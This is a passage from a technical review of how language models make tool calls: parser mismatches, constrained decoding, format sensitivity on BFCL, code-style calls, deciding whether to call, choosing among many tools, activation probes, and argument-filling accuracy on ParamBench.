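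A mismatch is easy to miss. *Tool Calling*, the documentation for vLLM, another popular server, gives sample code for a new parser. The code reports that there were no tool calls and passes the text on as an ordinary reply. If a parser does this when it finds nothing it recognises, a good call in the wrong notation looks like a decision not to call.

Parsers also differ in how much variation in format they accept. vLLM's parser for xLAM models accepts JSON on its own, in a code block, after a passage of reasoning, or between either of two kinds of tag. Its parser for Python-style calls does not allow ordinary text and a call in the same reply, so writing "Let me check that for you" before the call makes parsing fail.

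A call can also pass the parser and still have the wrong structure. Llama 3 models sometimes put quotation marks around a whole list, which makes it a string. vLLM lists this as a known issue, and it may explain some of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's many type errors.

### Five small models, three of them stuck at zero

An experiment from April 2025 measured how often software could parse the output of five models, with 1.3 to 3.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 test items. Each model ran zero-shot, then with three worked examples in the prompt, and then after fine-tuning with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

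| Model | Zero-shot | Three examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 7% | 89% | 99% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0% | 0% | over 99% |
| Three other models | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek-Coder's results are the easiest to interpret. Three examples can't teach a model much about tools, so DeepSeek-Coder could probably already write JSON and needed the examples to show it which JSON to write.

The zeros are harder to explain, because a model that is merely bad at JSON should sometimes get it right. With no successes in 5,000 attempts, the true success rate is very likely below 0.06%, which suggests that the same fault spoiled every reply. One possible fault is that the model doesn't stop after the call. If it writes a perfect call to `get_weather` and then adds a second copy of the call, an explanation or an invented user message, a strict parser that treats the whole reply as JSON will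 reject it. Some tests are this strict, including *Notation Matters*, which requires the model's entire response to be the call.

Phi-3-mini's zeros in the April 2025 experiment probably came from the prompt, the stopping rule or the parser rather than an inability to write parseable calls. In Qi's experiment, a model of that name got up to 86% of requests right without fine-tuning.

There is less evidence to explain the results of the other three models. Fine-tuning brought DeepSeek-Coder, the smallest of the five, to 99%, so larger models can probably learn JSON syntax too. A common training mistake would produce zero valid replies. Training software pads short examples to equal length with a filler token and ignores the filler when it computes the error. Many models have no filler token of their own, so developers often reuse the token that marks the end of a text. If the software then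 ignores every copy of that token, including the real one at the end of the answer, the model never learns to stop. This explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to test by cutting each reply after the first complete JSON object and parsing it again. If the share of valid replies rose from zero to about 90%, the models had learned the format and failed only to stop.

In the same experiment, adding random characters to the prompt lowered performance only slightly. Stray characters therefore seem to affect these models much less than the required output format does, though a model that already scored zero could not have scored lower.

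vLLM's documentation still warns that the smaller Llama models, such as the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, frequently fail to write calls in the correct format.

### Constrained decoding

A developer can prevent most format errors by restricting what the model is able to write. The simplest way is to write the beginning of the reply, for instance `{"name": "`, and let the model continue from there. Constrained decoding applies the same idea to every token:

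1. Before generation, the software converts the schema into a finite-state machine, which is a map of every position in a valid call and what may come next. In vLLM this can take several seconds the first time, after which the software reuses the result.
2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one.
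4. It picks a token from those that remain, moves to the next position on the map and repeats the process until the call is complete.

If $p(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$ and $A$ is the set of tokens allowed at that position, the new probability is

$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \quad \text{for } t \in A, \qquad p'(t) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

Suppose the user asks for the temperature in Oslo in kelvins. The model has written `"unit": "` and gives "kelvin" a probability of 60%, "celsius" 25% and "fahrenheit" 5%, with the rest spread over other tokens. (Real tokens are often shorter than a word, but the principle is the same.) The schema allows only Celsius and Fahrenheit, so their probabilities become 83% (25/30) and 17% (5/30). The most likely result is a valid call for Celsius, even though the user asked for kelvins and the model originally gave that unit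 the highest probability.

The guarantee therefore covers only form. Unless the reply hits its length limit, the call will parse, name an existing tool, include every required argument and use the right types. It may still name the wrong tool or give the wrong city. vLLM promises "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one". It also recommends describing the schema in the prompt, even though the software enforces it. Without that description, the model's most likely output may be in a different format, and the software has to choose among continuations to which the model gave low probability.

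The error counts from Yeats and colleagues give a rough upper limit on how much a schema could help. Errors that a schema can block affected 82% of items for Gemma-3-1b-it but only about 5% for Qwen3-8B, which failed on 11% overall. Even for Gemma, many of the repaired calls would presumably contain wrong values.

Many systems also leave the constraint off by default. vLLM enforces the schema if the developer names the function to call or requires the model to make some call. In the usual automatic mode, the model decides whether to call a function and generates text without the constraint, and the parser extracts any calls it can find. Requiring a call doesn't help when the right answer may be not to call, as on BFCL's abstention items, where it would force a well-formed but useless call.

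OpenAI's interface has a "strict" setting that enforces the schema even in automatic mode. According to vLLM's documentation, its server accepts the same setting but ignores it. A developer who moves a program from OpenAI's service to vLLM could therefore lose schema enforcement without seeing an error.

### How far scores move when only the format changes

The format-sensitivity test in BFCL version 4 repeats requests while varying details such as how the prompt lists the tools and whether the model must answer in Python, JSON or XML. Format sensitivity is mainly a concern in prompt mode.

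Chen, Chen and Kong (2026), in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, measured a related effect on 300 BFCL items with their own scorer. It required the keys `name` and `arguments`. A model that wrote `function_name` instead got no credit, even with the right function and the right values. They compared a prompt without format instructions with two prompts that specified the keys, one in the style of BFCL and one very short. The scores for Qwen3 models were:

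| Qwen3 model | No format instruction | BFCL-style instruction | Short instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 26.0% | 45.3% | |
| 1.7B | 50.7% | 64.0% | |
| 4B | 42.0% | 62.3% | |
| 8B | 58.0% | 72.3% | 79.3% |
| 14B | 64.3% | 67.3% | 79.3% |
| 32B | 77.7% | 60.7% | 69.7% |
| 235B | 80.7% | 73.0% | |

With the short instruction, the 8B model scored slightly higher than the 32B model did without an instruction. The largest effect was in another model family, where a format instruction alone raised Llama-3.1-70B's score by 65 points. Llama-3.1-70B must therefore have scored 35% or less without the instruction, and that score is a poor measure of its ability to call tools.

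Chen and colleagues also rescored the same outputs with a tolerant scorer, which accepts equivalent keys as well as everything the strict scorer accepts. For the 4B model, the BFCL-style instruction raised the strict score by 20 points, from 42% to 62.3%, but lowered the tolerant score by 9. The tolerant score was therefore at least 62.3% with the instruction and at least 71.3% without it. This means that without the instruction, at least 29% of the model's answers were wrong only in the name of a key. The instruction corrected key names but made other parts of some calls worse.

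By contrast, the BFCL-style instruction lowered the 32B model's score by 17 points under both scorers, so the model already used the right keys and the extra text made its calls worse. Most of these scores come from single runs, but a 17-point drop on 300 items is too large to be noise. Format instructions are therefore not a safe default for every model, and an instruction for the wrong format does more harm. On API-Bank, an older benchmark that expects calls in square brackets, Chen and colleagues found that the JSON instruction lowered the share of matching calls by 19 to 55 points.

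These results help explain why native mode often does better. Qwen3's own template already specifies the keys `name` and `arguments`, in the wording used to train the model, so the model does not have to infer them.

### Calls written as code

Models that have read a great deal of Python may find it easier to write a short program than a JSON object. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, the August 2026 study described earlier, tested this with the same 14 models. In the code condition, the prompt shows each tool as a Python function, and the model writes one script that calls the functions it needs. For the weather in two cities, the script might be:

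```python
import json
from stubs import get_weather
print(json.dumps(get_weather(city="Oslo", unit="celsius")))
print(json.dumps(get_weather(city="Bergen", unit="celsius")))
```

The functions are stand-ins that only return their arguments, so the scorer can read the calls from the printed output. If the script crashes, every call in it counts as wrong.

Ten models did better with code than with JSON and one, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the same. These 11 gained about 4 points on average, which for most individual models is within the margin of error. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra each gained 10.6 points. The other three models lost so much that the average over all 14 was slightly lower with code:

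| Kind of request | JSON | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Curated, one call, one tool available | 86.1% | 89.5% |
| Curated, one call, several tools available | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| Curated, several calls | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| From users, one call, one tool available | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| From users, one call, several tools available | 73.1% | 83.0% |
| From users, several calls | 66.1% | 56.8% |
| All | 78.6% | 77.0% |

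Much of the 14-point drop for code on curated requests for several calls comes from one formatting error. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini wrote the two characters `\n` where the script needed a real line break, so any script longer than one line crashed. Requests for several calls usually need more than one line. If three of the 14 models failed all of these requests, that alone would lower an average of 85.5% by about 18 points. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* reports that the gap narrows without these models but gives no figure.

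This probably happens because the script is itself an argument in a JSON tool call. JSON represents a line break inside a string as `\n`. If the model applies this rule twice, the script contains a literal backslash and n instead of a line break. So calls written as code can still fail because of JSON.

The researchers conclude that success with code depends on a model's generation. The dates don't fit this conclusion well, since GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, makes the error while GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, from August 2025, do not. The category averages also warrant some caution, because the study lists 24 user requests of one parallel type, but BFCL version 4 has only 16 according to EvalScope.

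A separate test with 32 tasks suggests that code works well for making many calls at once. Each task needed 7 to 48 independent calls, such as looking up the population of many countries. With code, 13 of the 14 models matched or beat their JSON score, and GPT-5 rose from 72% to 97%. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 made every required JSON call up to 70 calls, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. With code, it still got everything right at 100. GPT-5.6-Sol managed 100 calls with JSON too, so the limit depends on the model rather than on JSON itself. Code used more tokens than JSON below about 26 calls, but about 30% fewer at 48.

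### Choosing a tool in plain language

A model can also say which tools it needs in ordinary language instead of a structured format. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) has the model do this first, then uses a separate step to write the reply to the user. Across 6,400 trials with ten models, this raised accuracy by 18.4 percentage points compared with structured tool calling. Open models gained 26.1 points and closed models gained 10.6.

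The larger gain for open models fits the other evidence that weaker or less practised models lose more performance when they have to follow a set format. But the method also separates choosing a tool from writing the answer, so either that or the change in format could have helped. The method also leaves part of the problem unsolved. A program can easily recognise a tool's name in a sentence, but it also has to read the tool's inputs, such as the city and unit for `get_weather`.

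## Deciding whether to call and which tool to use

A model that can write a readable call must still decide whether the request needs one and which tool fits. It can miss a needed call or make one it shouldn't, for example before the user has given a necessary detail. Training a model to call tools more readily can reduce missed calls but increase inappropriate ones.

The trade-off makes accuracy scores easy to misread. Suppose that a share $p$ of requests need a call, and that the model misses a fraction $m$ of those calls and makes an unneeded call on a fraction $u$ of the other requests. It then makes the right decision on a share

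$$p(1-m) + (1-p)(1-u)$$

of all requests. A model that never calls a tool has $m=1$ and $u=0$, so it scores $1-p$. That is 50% if half the requests need a call, and 90% if only a tenth do.

### Missed and unneeded calls in Bulgarian

The smallest model that Emanuilov (2025) tested in *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* got exactly this 50%. Emanuilov fine-tuned BgGPT, a family of Bulgarian models built on Google's Gemma 2, on about 10,000 conversations involving tools. The fine-tuned versions are called Tucan. Half of the test's 120 cases need a call. In the other half, the question has nothing to do with the tools, there are no tools, or the user has left out a required detail.

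| Size | BgGPT | Tucan | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6B | 50.0% | 78.8% | Missed calls fall from 60 to 12 |
| 9B | 78.3% | 86.7% | Unneeded calls fall from 14 to 0 |
| 27B | 86.7% | 87.5% | All errors fall from about 16 to 15 |

BgGPT-2.6B missed all 60 required calls and handled the other 60 cases correctly. It may have attempted some of the missed calls, though. The scoring software detects calls only inside a marked block, so it would count a call written anywhere else as missed.

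After fine-tuning, the 2.6B model got 40 of the 60 required calls fully right. Its scores imply that it also made five or six unneeded calls, up from none before. This trade-off is expected, but here the gain in correct calls outweighed the unneeded ones.

The 9B model had the opposite problem of calling the tool when it should have asked the user for a missing detail. It got only 6 of the 20 such cases right, and the other 14 probably account for all 14 of its unneeded calls. Tucan-9B got all 20 right, probably because about two thirds of the training conversations include a request for clarification. However, its total errors fell only from 26 to 16, so errors on requests that do need a call must have risen from 12 to 16. With so few cases, the rise could be chance, but there is no sign that fine-tuning improved the 9B model's calls themselves. Wrong arguments became the most common remaining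 error in the stronger Tucan models.

### Declining and asking for details

BFCL's abstention items check only that the model makes no call, so a model can pass by inventing tomorrow's weather. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests what the model does instead. Each of its 3,652 items has four prepared replies: a tool call, a question to the user, an admission that the model can't help, and a direct answer. The direct answer is always wrong because every question needs a tool. For open models, a model's choice is the reply it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length.

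The mismatches are subtler than BFCL's. For example, a user might ask for a student's grades when the only tool looks up student records. Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters chose correctly on 49%, 51% and 49% of items, so size made little difference. Even with no tools available, they preferred a tool call on 21% to 23% of items, and Llama-3.1-8B did so on 67%. The Llama models called tools too often, while the Qwen models often avoided a call but very rarely responded that they couldn't help.

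Ross and colleagues then trained an 8B model in three ways. The first used ordinary tool-calling data, and the second added correct replies from a *When2Call* training set. The third began with the ordinary data and then used preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse reply to the same request.

| Training of the 8B model | *When2Call* accuracy | BFCL user requests, correct calls | BFCL irrelevant requests, correctly declined |
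|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool data | 49.1% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| With *When2Call* replies added | 68.2% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| With preference training | 70.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Adding examples of abstention made the model too cautious, and it lost almost five points on requests that needed a call. Preference training avoided that loss. It isn't clear that the method alone explains this, because the preference data also included correct calls paired with deliberately damaged ones. In a 4B model, preference training still lowered the score on correct calls by four points, compared with six for adding abstention examples.

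Newer and larger models still make both kinds of error. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) separates a model's judgment of whether it needs a tool from what it does. On tasks that need external tools, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 omitted required tools at rates of 43% and 44%, even though they rarely misjudged the need. On tasks that need no external tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning overused tools at a rate of 86%. A single measure of eagerness to call tools can't describe these models, because the same model can call too little on some tasks and too much on others.

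### Whether reasoning leads to invented tools

Training a model to reason can make unneeded calls much more common. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests for 296 tools, then withheld the tool each request needed. The model had either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a weather question. Another language model judged whether the reply invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

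| Model | No tools | Irrelevant tool only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| After training to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| After training to reason, then call | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

Both versions of Qwen2.5-7B were trained on the same tool tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The version that reasoned first also became better at using tools, raising its score on BFCL's basic multi-turn items from 13.6% to 23.5%. A benchmark containing only tasks with a suitable tool would therefore have shown an improvement but not the new problem.

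Yin and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the reasoning step. Their comparison supports this but doesn't prove it, because the version that reasoned before calling tools also learned much more from the training, which may explain some of the extra invented tools. Its reward on the training task rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the reward for the version that called tools directly rose only to 0.28. A separate run provides better evidence. The rate of invented tools still rose when they trained the model only on school mathematics problems, without tools.

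The evidence is weaker for models with an optional reasoning mode. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in Qwen3 models, where reasoning reduced unneeded calls and increased missed ones. The two studies seem to measure different things. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B called the irrelevant tool on about 1% of prompts in the study by Ke and colleagues, which counted only actual calls, while the judge in *The Reasoning Trap* flagged 36%. So it seems that reinforcement learning for reasoning can make invented tools far more common, but switching on the reasoning mode of a finished model has no consistent effect.

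Preference training afterwards partly corrected the problem in the Qwen2.5 model. It lowered the rate of invented tools from 90% to 56% when the model had no tools, but the model's reward on the tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

### From invented names to long lists

Early work on choosing a tool often gave the model no list to choose from. In *Gorilla* (2023), the paper that began the Berkeley project, Patil, Zhang and colleagues asked models to write code that loads a suitable machine-learning model from public collections such as Hugging Face. General models of the time, including GPT-4, often named APIs that did not exist, while a fine-tuned 7B LLaMA model did so far less often. The researchers also trained a version with retrieved documentation in the prompt, so that it could take the call from the documentation instead of from memory and adapt when the documentation changed.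 Irrelevant retrieved documents could make this version's answers worse.

Models now usually receive the tool descriptions in the prompt, and the error counts from Yeats and colleagues showed that they rarely invent tool names when the list is short. Long lists are harder. *LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) added unrelated tools to 858 BFCL requests until each list had between 49 and 741 tools, and varied the position of the correct one. The table gives each model's best and worst accuracy on the simplest requests.

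| Model | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 76% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 45% |
| ToolACE-8B | 92% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 9% |

The best scores are close together, so a test with a short list of tools would hardly distinguish these models. With 741 tools, ToolACE-8B scored anywhere from 28% to 71% depending on where the correct tool was in the list, and it tended to do better when the tool came later. Kate and colleagues attribute some of the lost accuracy to formatting failures and invented names as well as poor choices, which suggests that very long prompts disrupt the whole task.

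Unrelated tools are much less of a problem for recent frontier models. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, 14 models answered 31 requests, first with only the relevant tools and then with a list of 128, most from unrelated domains. Accuracy with JSON calls fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points, which is less than one request per model. Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly better with the long list and GPT-5-nano lost almost ten points, but with so few requests, only the average is informative.

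### When the tools resemble each other

Even strong models still have trouble choosing between similar tools. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) describes several kinds of distractor tool, including near-duplicates, such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`, and tools that are right only at a later step, such as `update_event` before the model knows the event's ID.

*TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 128 deliberately confusable tools for retail and telecom customer service. GPT-5.4 chose the correct next tool 57.2% of the time. The test replaced each wrong choice with the correct call before moving on, so earlier mistakes did not cause later ones.

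They then showed GPT-5.4 only five of the 128 tools at each step, chosen using records of which tools had followed similar steps in past successful conversations. Accuracy rose by less than five points, to 61.9%, so the length of the list was probably not the main difficulty. When the model still failed, either the shortlist had left out the correct tool or the model had chosen the wrong one from the five.

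A bad shortlist of tools can make a model's choices less accurate. On API-Bank, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 82.4% of the time with the full list. Its accuracy fell to 72.7% with five tools selected by matching their descriptions to the conversation, but rose to 88.3% with five selected using past conversations. The better method needs examples of the same tools in use, so the whole system is no longer zero-shot, even though the model has had no extra training.

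A shortlist is hard to avoid when there are thousands of tools. *ToolSearcher* (2026) reports that with ordinary retrieval, Qwen3-4B's F1 score, which penalises both missing and unnecessary tools, fell from 0.50 with 4,000 tools to 0.42 with 8,000, and fell further with 16,000. Longer lists mostly harm the model's choice of tool. When *JTPRO* (2026) doubled a list from 500 to 1,000 tools, models chose the right tool less often, but they still filled in the arguments well when they did choose it.

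### Reading and changing the choice inside the model

The model's internal activations give some evidence about where these errors arise. As a model reads a prompt, each layer updates every token's hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer.

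Their method needs two or three example requests per tool and no training. They average the hidden states for the requests that need `get_weather`, which gives a "tool vector" $\bar{h}_{\text{weather}}$, and do the same for every other tool. To predict which tool a new request needs, they find the tool vector closest in direction to its hidden state $h$. To switch the choice from the weather tool to, say, a translation tool, they add a multiple of the difference between the two vectors:

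$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_{\text{translate}} - \bar{h}_{\text{weather}}).$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The model then writes its answer as usual.

On a list of 15 invented tools, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of pairs across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Without the change, the models named that tool in at most 1% of cases. Many of the failures occur because a change at the last layer affects only the first token of the answer, so it can't turn `get_weather` into `get_news`, since both begin with "get".

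To test whether such a change only makes the model more likely to write a certain word, Wu and colleagues removed the part of the change that directly raises the scores of the tool names. At the last layer, almost no calls then switched, but at the most effective middle layers of three models, at least 92% of the switches remained. The model therefore makes part of the choice before it begins to convert that choice into words.

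The switching results are better evidence for this than the prediction results. A separate text-embedding model that saw only the request could identify the needed tool about as well, so the hidden state may partly reflect the request's topic rather than a choice of tool.

The method also fails where the models themselves have trouble choosing a tool. The vectors for `send_email` and `send_message` are nearly parallel, and no attempt to switch between them worked. With ToolBench, a collection of real public web APIs, the change usually led the model to the right domain, such as finance, but to the right API in only about a third of pairs. Some selection errors may therefore arise because the model barely distinguishes two tools internally.

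Wrong calls were more common when a request's hidden state was about equally close to two tool vectors. When a wrong call was compared with a right one, the wrong call had the smaller gap between its two closest tool vectors 61% to 78% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The four models made only 13 to 61 errors each, which is too few to set up a reliable warning for wrong calls.

A model's decision whether to call a tool can also be detected from its activations before it writes anything. Ke and colleagues trained small detectors on the activations of six models, and in nearly every case the detectors ranked prompts that led to missed or unneeded calls above other prompts at least 90% of the time. Randomly chosen neurons worked about as well as the same number of specially selected ones, so the signal does not depend on a few special neurons, despite the study's title.

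They also changed the activations to discourage calls. Doing this on every prompt produced the usual trade-off. In Qwen3-14B, calls when there were no tools fell from 42% to 2%, but correct calls when a call was necessary also fell, from 77% to 58%. They then intervened only when a detector predicted an error, discouraging or encouraging a call depending on the error. Averaged over the six models, unneeded calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6% and correct calls rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. About half of that rise comes from one model, Gemma-3-4B, which went from 8% to 51%. Still, the result suggests that missed and unneeded calls can both be reduced when the type of error can be predicted.

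## Filling in the arguments

A call to the right tool can match the schema and still contain a wrong value, as the Fahrenheit call to `get_weather` does. Constrained decoding therefore does little to improve the accuracy of a model that already writes valid calls. When *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested it on BFCL with Llama and Mistral models that already wrote valid calls, accuracy changed by 0.0 points.

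Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Getting the Parameters Right* that only 2.1% of the failed calls by seven frontier models broke the schema. If a model fails half of its calls, enforcing the schema could therefore fix at most about one call in a hundred.

At least some of the other failures are errors in meaning, not just wording. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare arguments with the reference by meaning, five frontier models still got arguments wrong on 17% to 21% of the requests that needed a call. Every model's most common error was about time, such as a wrong date range, and affected 8% to 10% of requests. Human reviewers agreed with 88% to 93% of a sample of GPT-5.2's verdicts, so most of the errors are real.

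### Where the values come from

A correct value does not have to appear in the user's request. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists five ways a model can get the value: copy it from text in view, take it from an earlier tool's output, convert it to another format, use a default from the schema, or infer it.

Values that the model doesn't copy from the request are hard to check, even for another model. Ma and colleagues asked seven models to judge individual arguments. These judges accepted correct default values 14 to 51 points less often than correct values that appeared in the request, although the schema they were given stated the default. In another test, the researchers removed the text containing the right value and left a wrong value in view. All four judges in that test tended to score the wrong value higher.

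An inferred value may also depend on what the model knows, such as the ticker AAPL when a user asks about Apple shares. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, point out that generated training data tends to repeat such popular values, and suspect that models do worse on obscure companies. Fine-tuning on their more varied data led to BFCL scores about 7 points higher than fine-tuning on the same amount of data from two earlier methods. But they varied the wording of requests as well as the values, so the gain may not come from the values.

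Yu and colleagues concentrate on three difficulties, with examples from software that manages cloud networks.

The first is nesting, where an argument is itself a structure with further structures inside it. A tool that lists network routes, for instance, takes a list of filters, and each filter contains a list of values:

```json
{"Filters": [{"Key": "Status", "Value": ["Active"]}]}
```

Constrained decoding can get all the brackets right and still leave "Active" in the wrong filter.

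Fields can also depend on each other. In one tool, the call must include `NextHopId` if `NextHopType` is "RouterInterface". Public schemas rarely state such rules in a form that software can enforce. The rule is usually in the field's written description, so a call that breaks it may still pass the schema check.

Finally, the value may be in an earlier tool's output. `DescribeVpcs` returns a user's private networks, and `DescribeVSwitches` needs the `VpcId` of one of them. The output can have dozens of fields, and the model has to pick the right field from the right network.

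### ParamBench and its five levels

Yu and colleagues built ParamBench to measure these difficulties. It has 1,022 items based on 81 cloud-network APIs. Some items come from verified records of an industrial agent system, and the researchers generated the hard ones from the schemas. Each item names the tool and supplies the earlier outputs, so the model only has to fill in the arguments.

A fixed rule assigns each item the first level that fits:

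| Level | Nesting depth | Fields that depend on another field | Values from earlier outputs | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | None | 102 |
| 2 | At most 1 | None | At most one, at the top level of the output | 198 |
| 3 | At most 2 | None | Any number | 208 |
| 4 | At most 3 | At least one | Any number | 256 |
| 5 | Everything else | | | 258 |

The levels are only a rough guide to difficulty. At depth 3, an item without dependent fields is level 5, but adding one lowers it to level 4. The rule also leaves out some of the reasoning an item requires. In the example Yu and colleagues print in full, a user reports slow queries on a database and asks for performance data from 03:00 to 09:00 Beijing time. The model must take the database's ID from an earlier output, translate the request into three metric names, and convert the times to UTC, which moves the start to the previous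 day. The last two steps don't affect the level. The researchers label this item level 5, but its four arguments aren't nested, so it should be level 3 or 4 under the published rule.

The results by level are for Qwen3-8B, on 293 test items whose APIs are not in the training data. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got 85% of level 1 items right but none at level 5. The full method described below hardly changed the level 1 score and added 3, 11, 5 and 12 percentage points at levels 2 to 5. Level 5 has only 52 test items, so 12 points is about six calls. The gains by level add up to about 20 more correct calls, but the rise in the overall score from 23.0% to 33.1% implies about 30. The two sets of figures probably come from different runs.

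### A probe that predicts wrong values

A model's activations contain information about whether the next value will be right, much as they do about its choice of tool. Yu and colleagues read this information with a probe, which is a small classifier trained on hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. For argument $j$, the probe takes the hidden state $h_j$ just before the model writes the value and computes

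$$r_j = \sigma(w^\top h_j + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is a logistic regression, and $r_j$ is the estimated probability that the value will be correct. To fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, the researchers let the model sample values for requests with known answers and labelled each value as matching the reference or not. The most informative layer was about two thirds of the way through the model.

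The probe scores the right value above the wrong one in 98.6% of ParamBench pairs, compared with 91.4% for the probability that the model assigns to its own words. On NESTFUL, a benchmark of chained calls, the probe's figure drops to 77% for Qwen3-8B and 71% for Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing would give 50%.

Yu and colleagues say that the probe is specific to a dataset, model and sampling temperature, but don't explain why. One likely reason is that some fields in a dataset are easy to fill in and others are hard. A probe can score well by recognising which kind of field comes next, which helps little with different tools. The probe also learns what counts as correct in a particular benchmark, including its preferred formats. A classifier given only each field's name would show how much of the 98.6% comes from recognising the kind of field.

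The researchers use the probe to create extra training data:

1. Fine-tune the model on a small set of requests with reference answers.
2. Fit a probe to the fine-tuned model, using the same requests.
3. Have the fine-tuned model write seven candidate calls for each request in a second set, which has no reference answers.
4. Average the probe's scores over the $m$ arguments of each candidate, $s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j r_j$. Keep the best candidate if its average passes a threshold, typically 0.9 or 0.95.
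5. Fine-tune the original model on the reference answers plus the calls that passed.

Averaging can hide a single bad argument. If nine arguments score 0.99 and the tenth scores 0.2, the average is 0.91 and the call passes the lower threshold, even though it probably has a wrong value.

### What training added

Yu and colleagues trained five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on ParamBench and six existing benchmarks, separately for each benchmark. They converted every item so that the model received the tool and only had to fill in its arguments. The score is exact match, which counts a call as correct only if all its arguments equal the reference. These are averages over the five models:

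| Benchmark | Zero-shot | Ordinary fine-tuning | Probe-filtered training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParamBench | 12.1% | 21.2% | 30.3% |
| NESTFUL | 6.5% | 26.2% | 31.3% |
| ComplexFuncBench | 11.5% | 33.8% | 41.3% |
| BFCL | 19.3% | 67.7% | 74.0% |
| xLAM | 20.0% | 66.7% | 79.3% |
| Seal-Tools | 28.2% | 69.8% | 79.1% |
| API-Bank | 40.3% | 76.0% | 81.9% |
| Average | 19.7% | 51.6% | 59.6% |

All five starting models were base models, so the 32-point gain from ordinary fine-tuning is weak evidence about instruction-tuned models. The base models often failed to write a well-formed set of arguments, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.0% on ParamBench. The gain measures the gap between a fine-tuned model and one without tool practice.

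The gain on ParamBench looks much smaller next to the results for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, which the study reports separately. Without further fine-tuning, this model got 31.7% right, more than the base version got after ordinary fine-tuning (23.0%) or probe-filtered training (28.7%). Three runs of probe-filtered training on the instruction-tuned model, with different random seeds, scored 26%, 28% and 34%, which shows no sign of a benefit. The training did improve the same model's score on ComplexFuncBench, from 35.6% to 42.3%, and it raised the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B's score on ParamBench from 26.3% to between 33% and 38%.

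The evidence for the probe itself is better, since probe-filtered training beat ordinary fine-tuning in all 35 combinations of model and benchmark. Other ways of using the unlabelled requests did worse on average. Keeping every answer gave 53.9%, taking a majority vote among the candidates gave 48.9%, and selecting the model's most probable answers gave 44.2%. Some of those averages include runs that apparently broke down. For instance, Qwen3-14B scored 7.1% on API-Bank when trained on its most probable answers, compared with 77.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Qwen3-8B, the most stable model in the comparison, probe filtering added about 3 points to ordinary fine-tuning, compared with an average of 8.

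The probe can also choose among several calls when the model is in use. With 13 candidates per request, this added 3 to 10 points on ParamBench after probe-filtered training, but only about one point on ComplexFuncBench.

### When exact match rejects a good call

Exact match penalizes calls with many arguments, because one wrong value makes the whole call wrong. If a model gets each value right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it gets all $m$ values right with probability $q^m$. With $q = 0.8$ and five arguments, that is 33%. A model can therefore score low on ParamBench even when most of its values are correct. The fully trained Qwen3-8B gets 33.1% of calls right, but its F1 score for individual fields is 79.8%.

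A single wrong value can ruin a call, so this strictness is often appropriate, but not when the difference from the reference doesn't matter. The reranking results suggest that this happens fairly often. For Qwen3-14B after probe-filtered training, the most successful strategy on ParamBench only deleted fields and left the remaining values unchanged. It raised exact match from 35.8% to 44.4%, so at least 8% of the calls had been wrong only because of extra fields. An extra field can change the result, for example by adding an unwanted filter. But if it states the default, as `"days": 1` does in the Oslo call, the tool behaves the same way without it.

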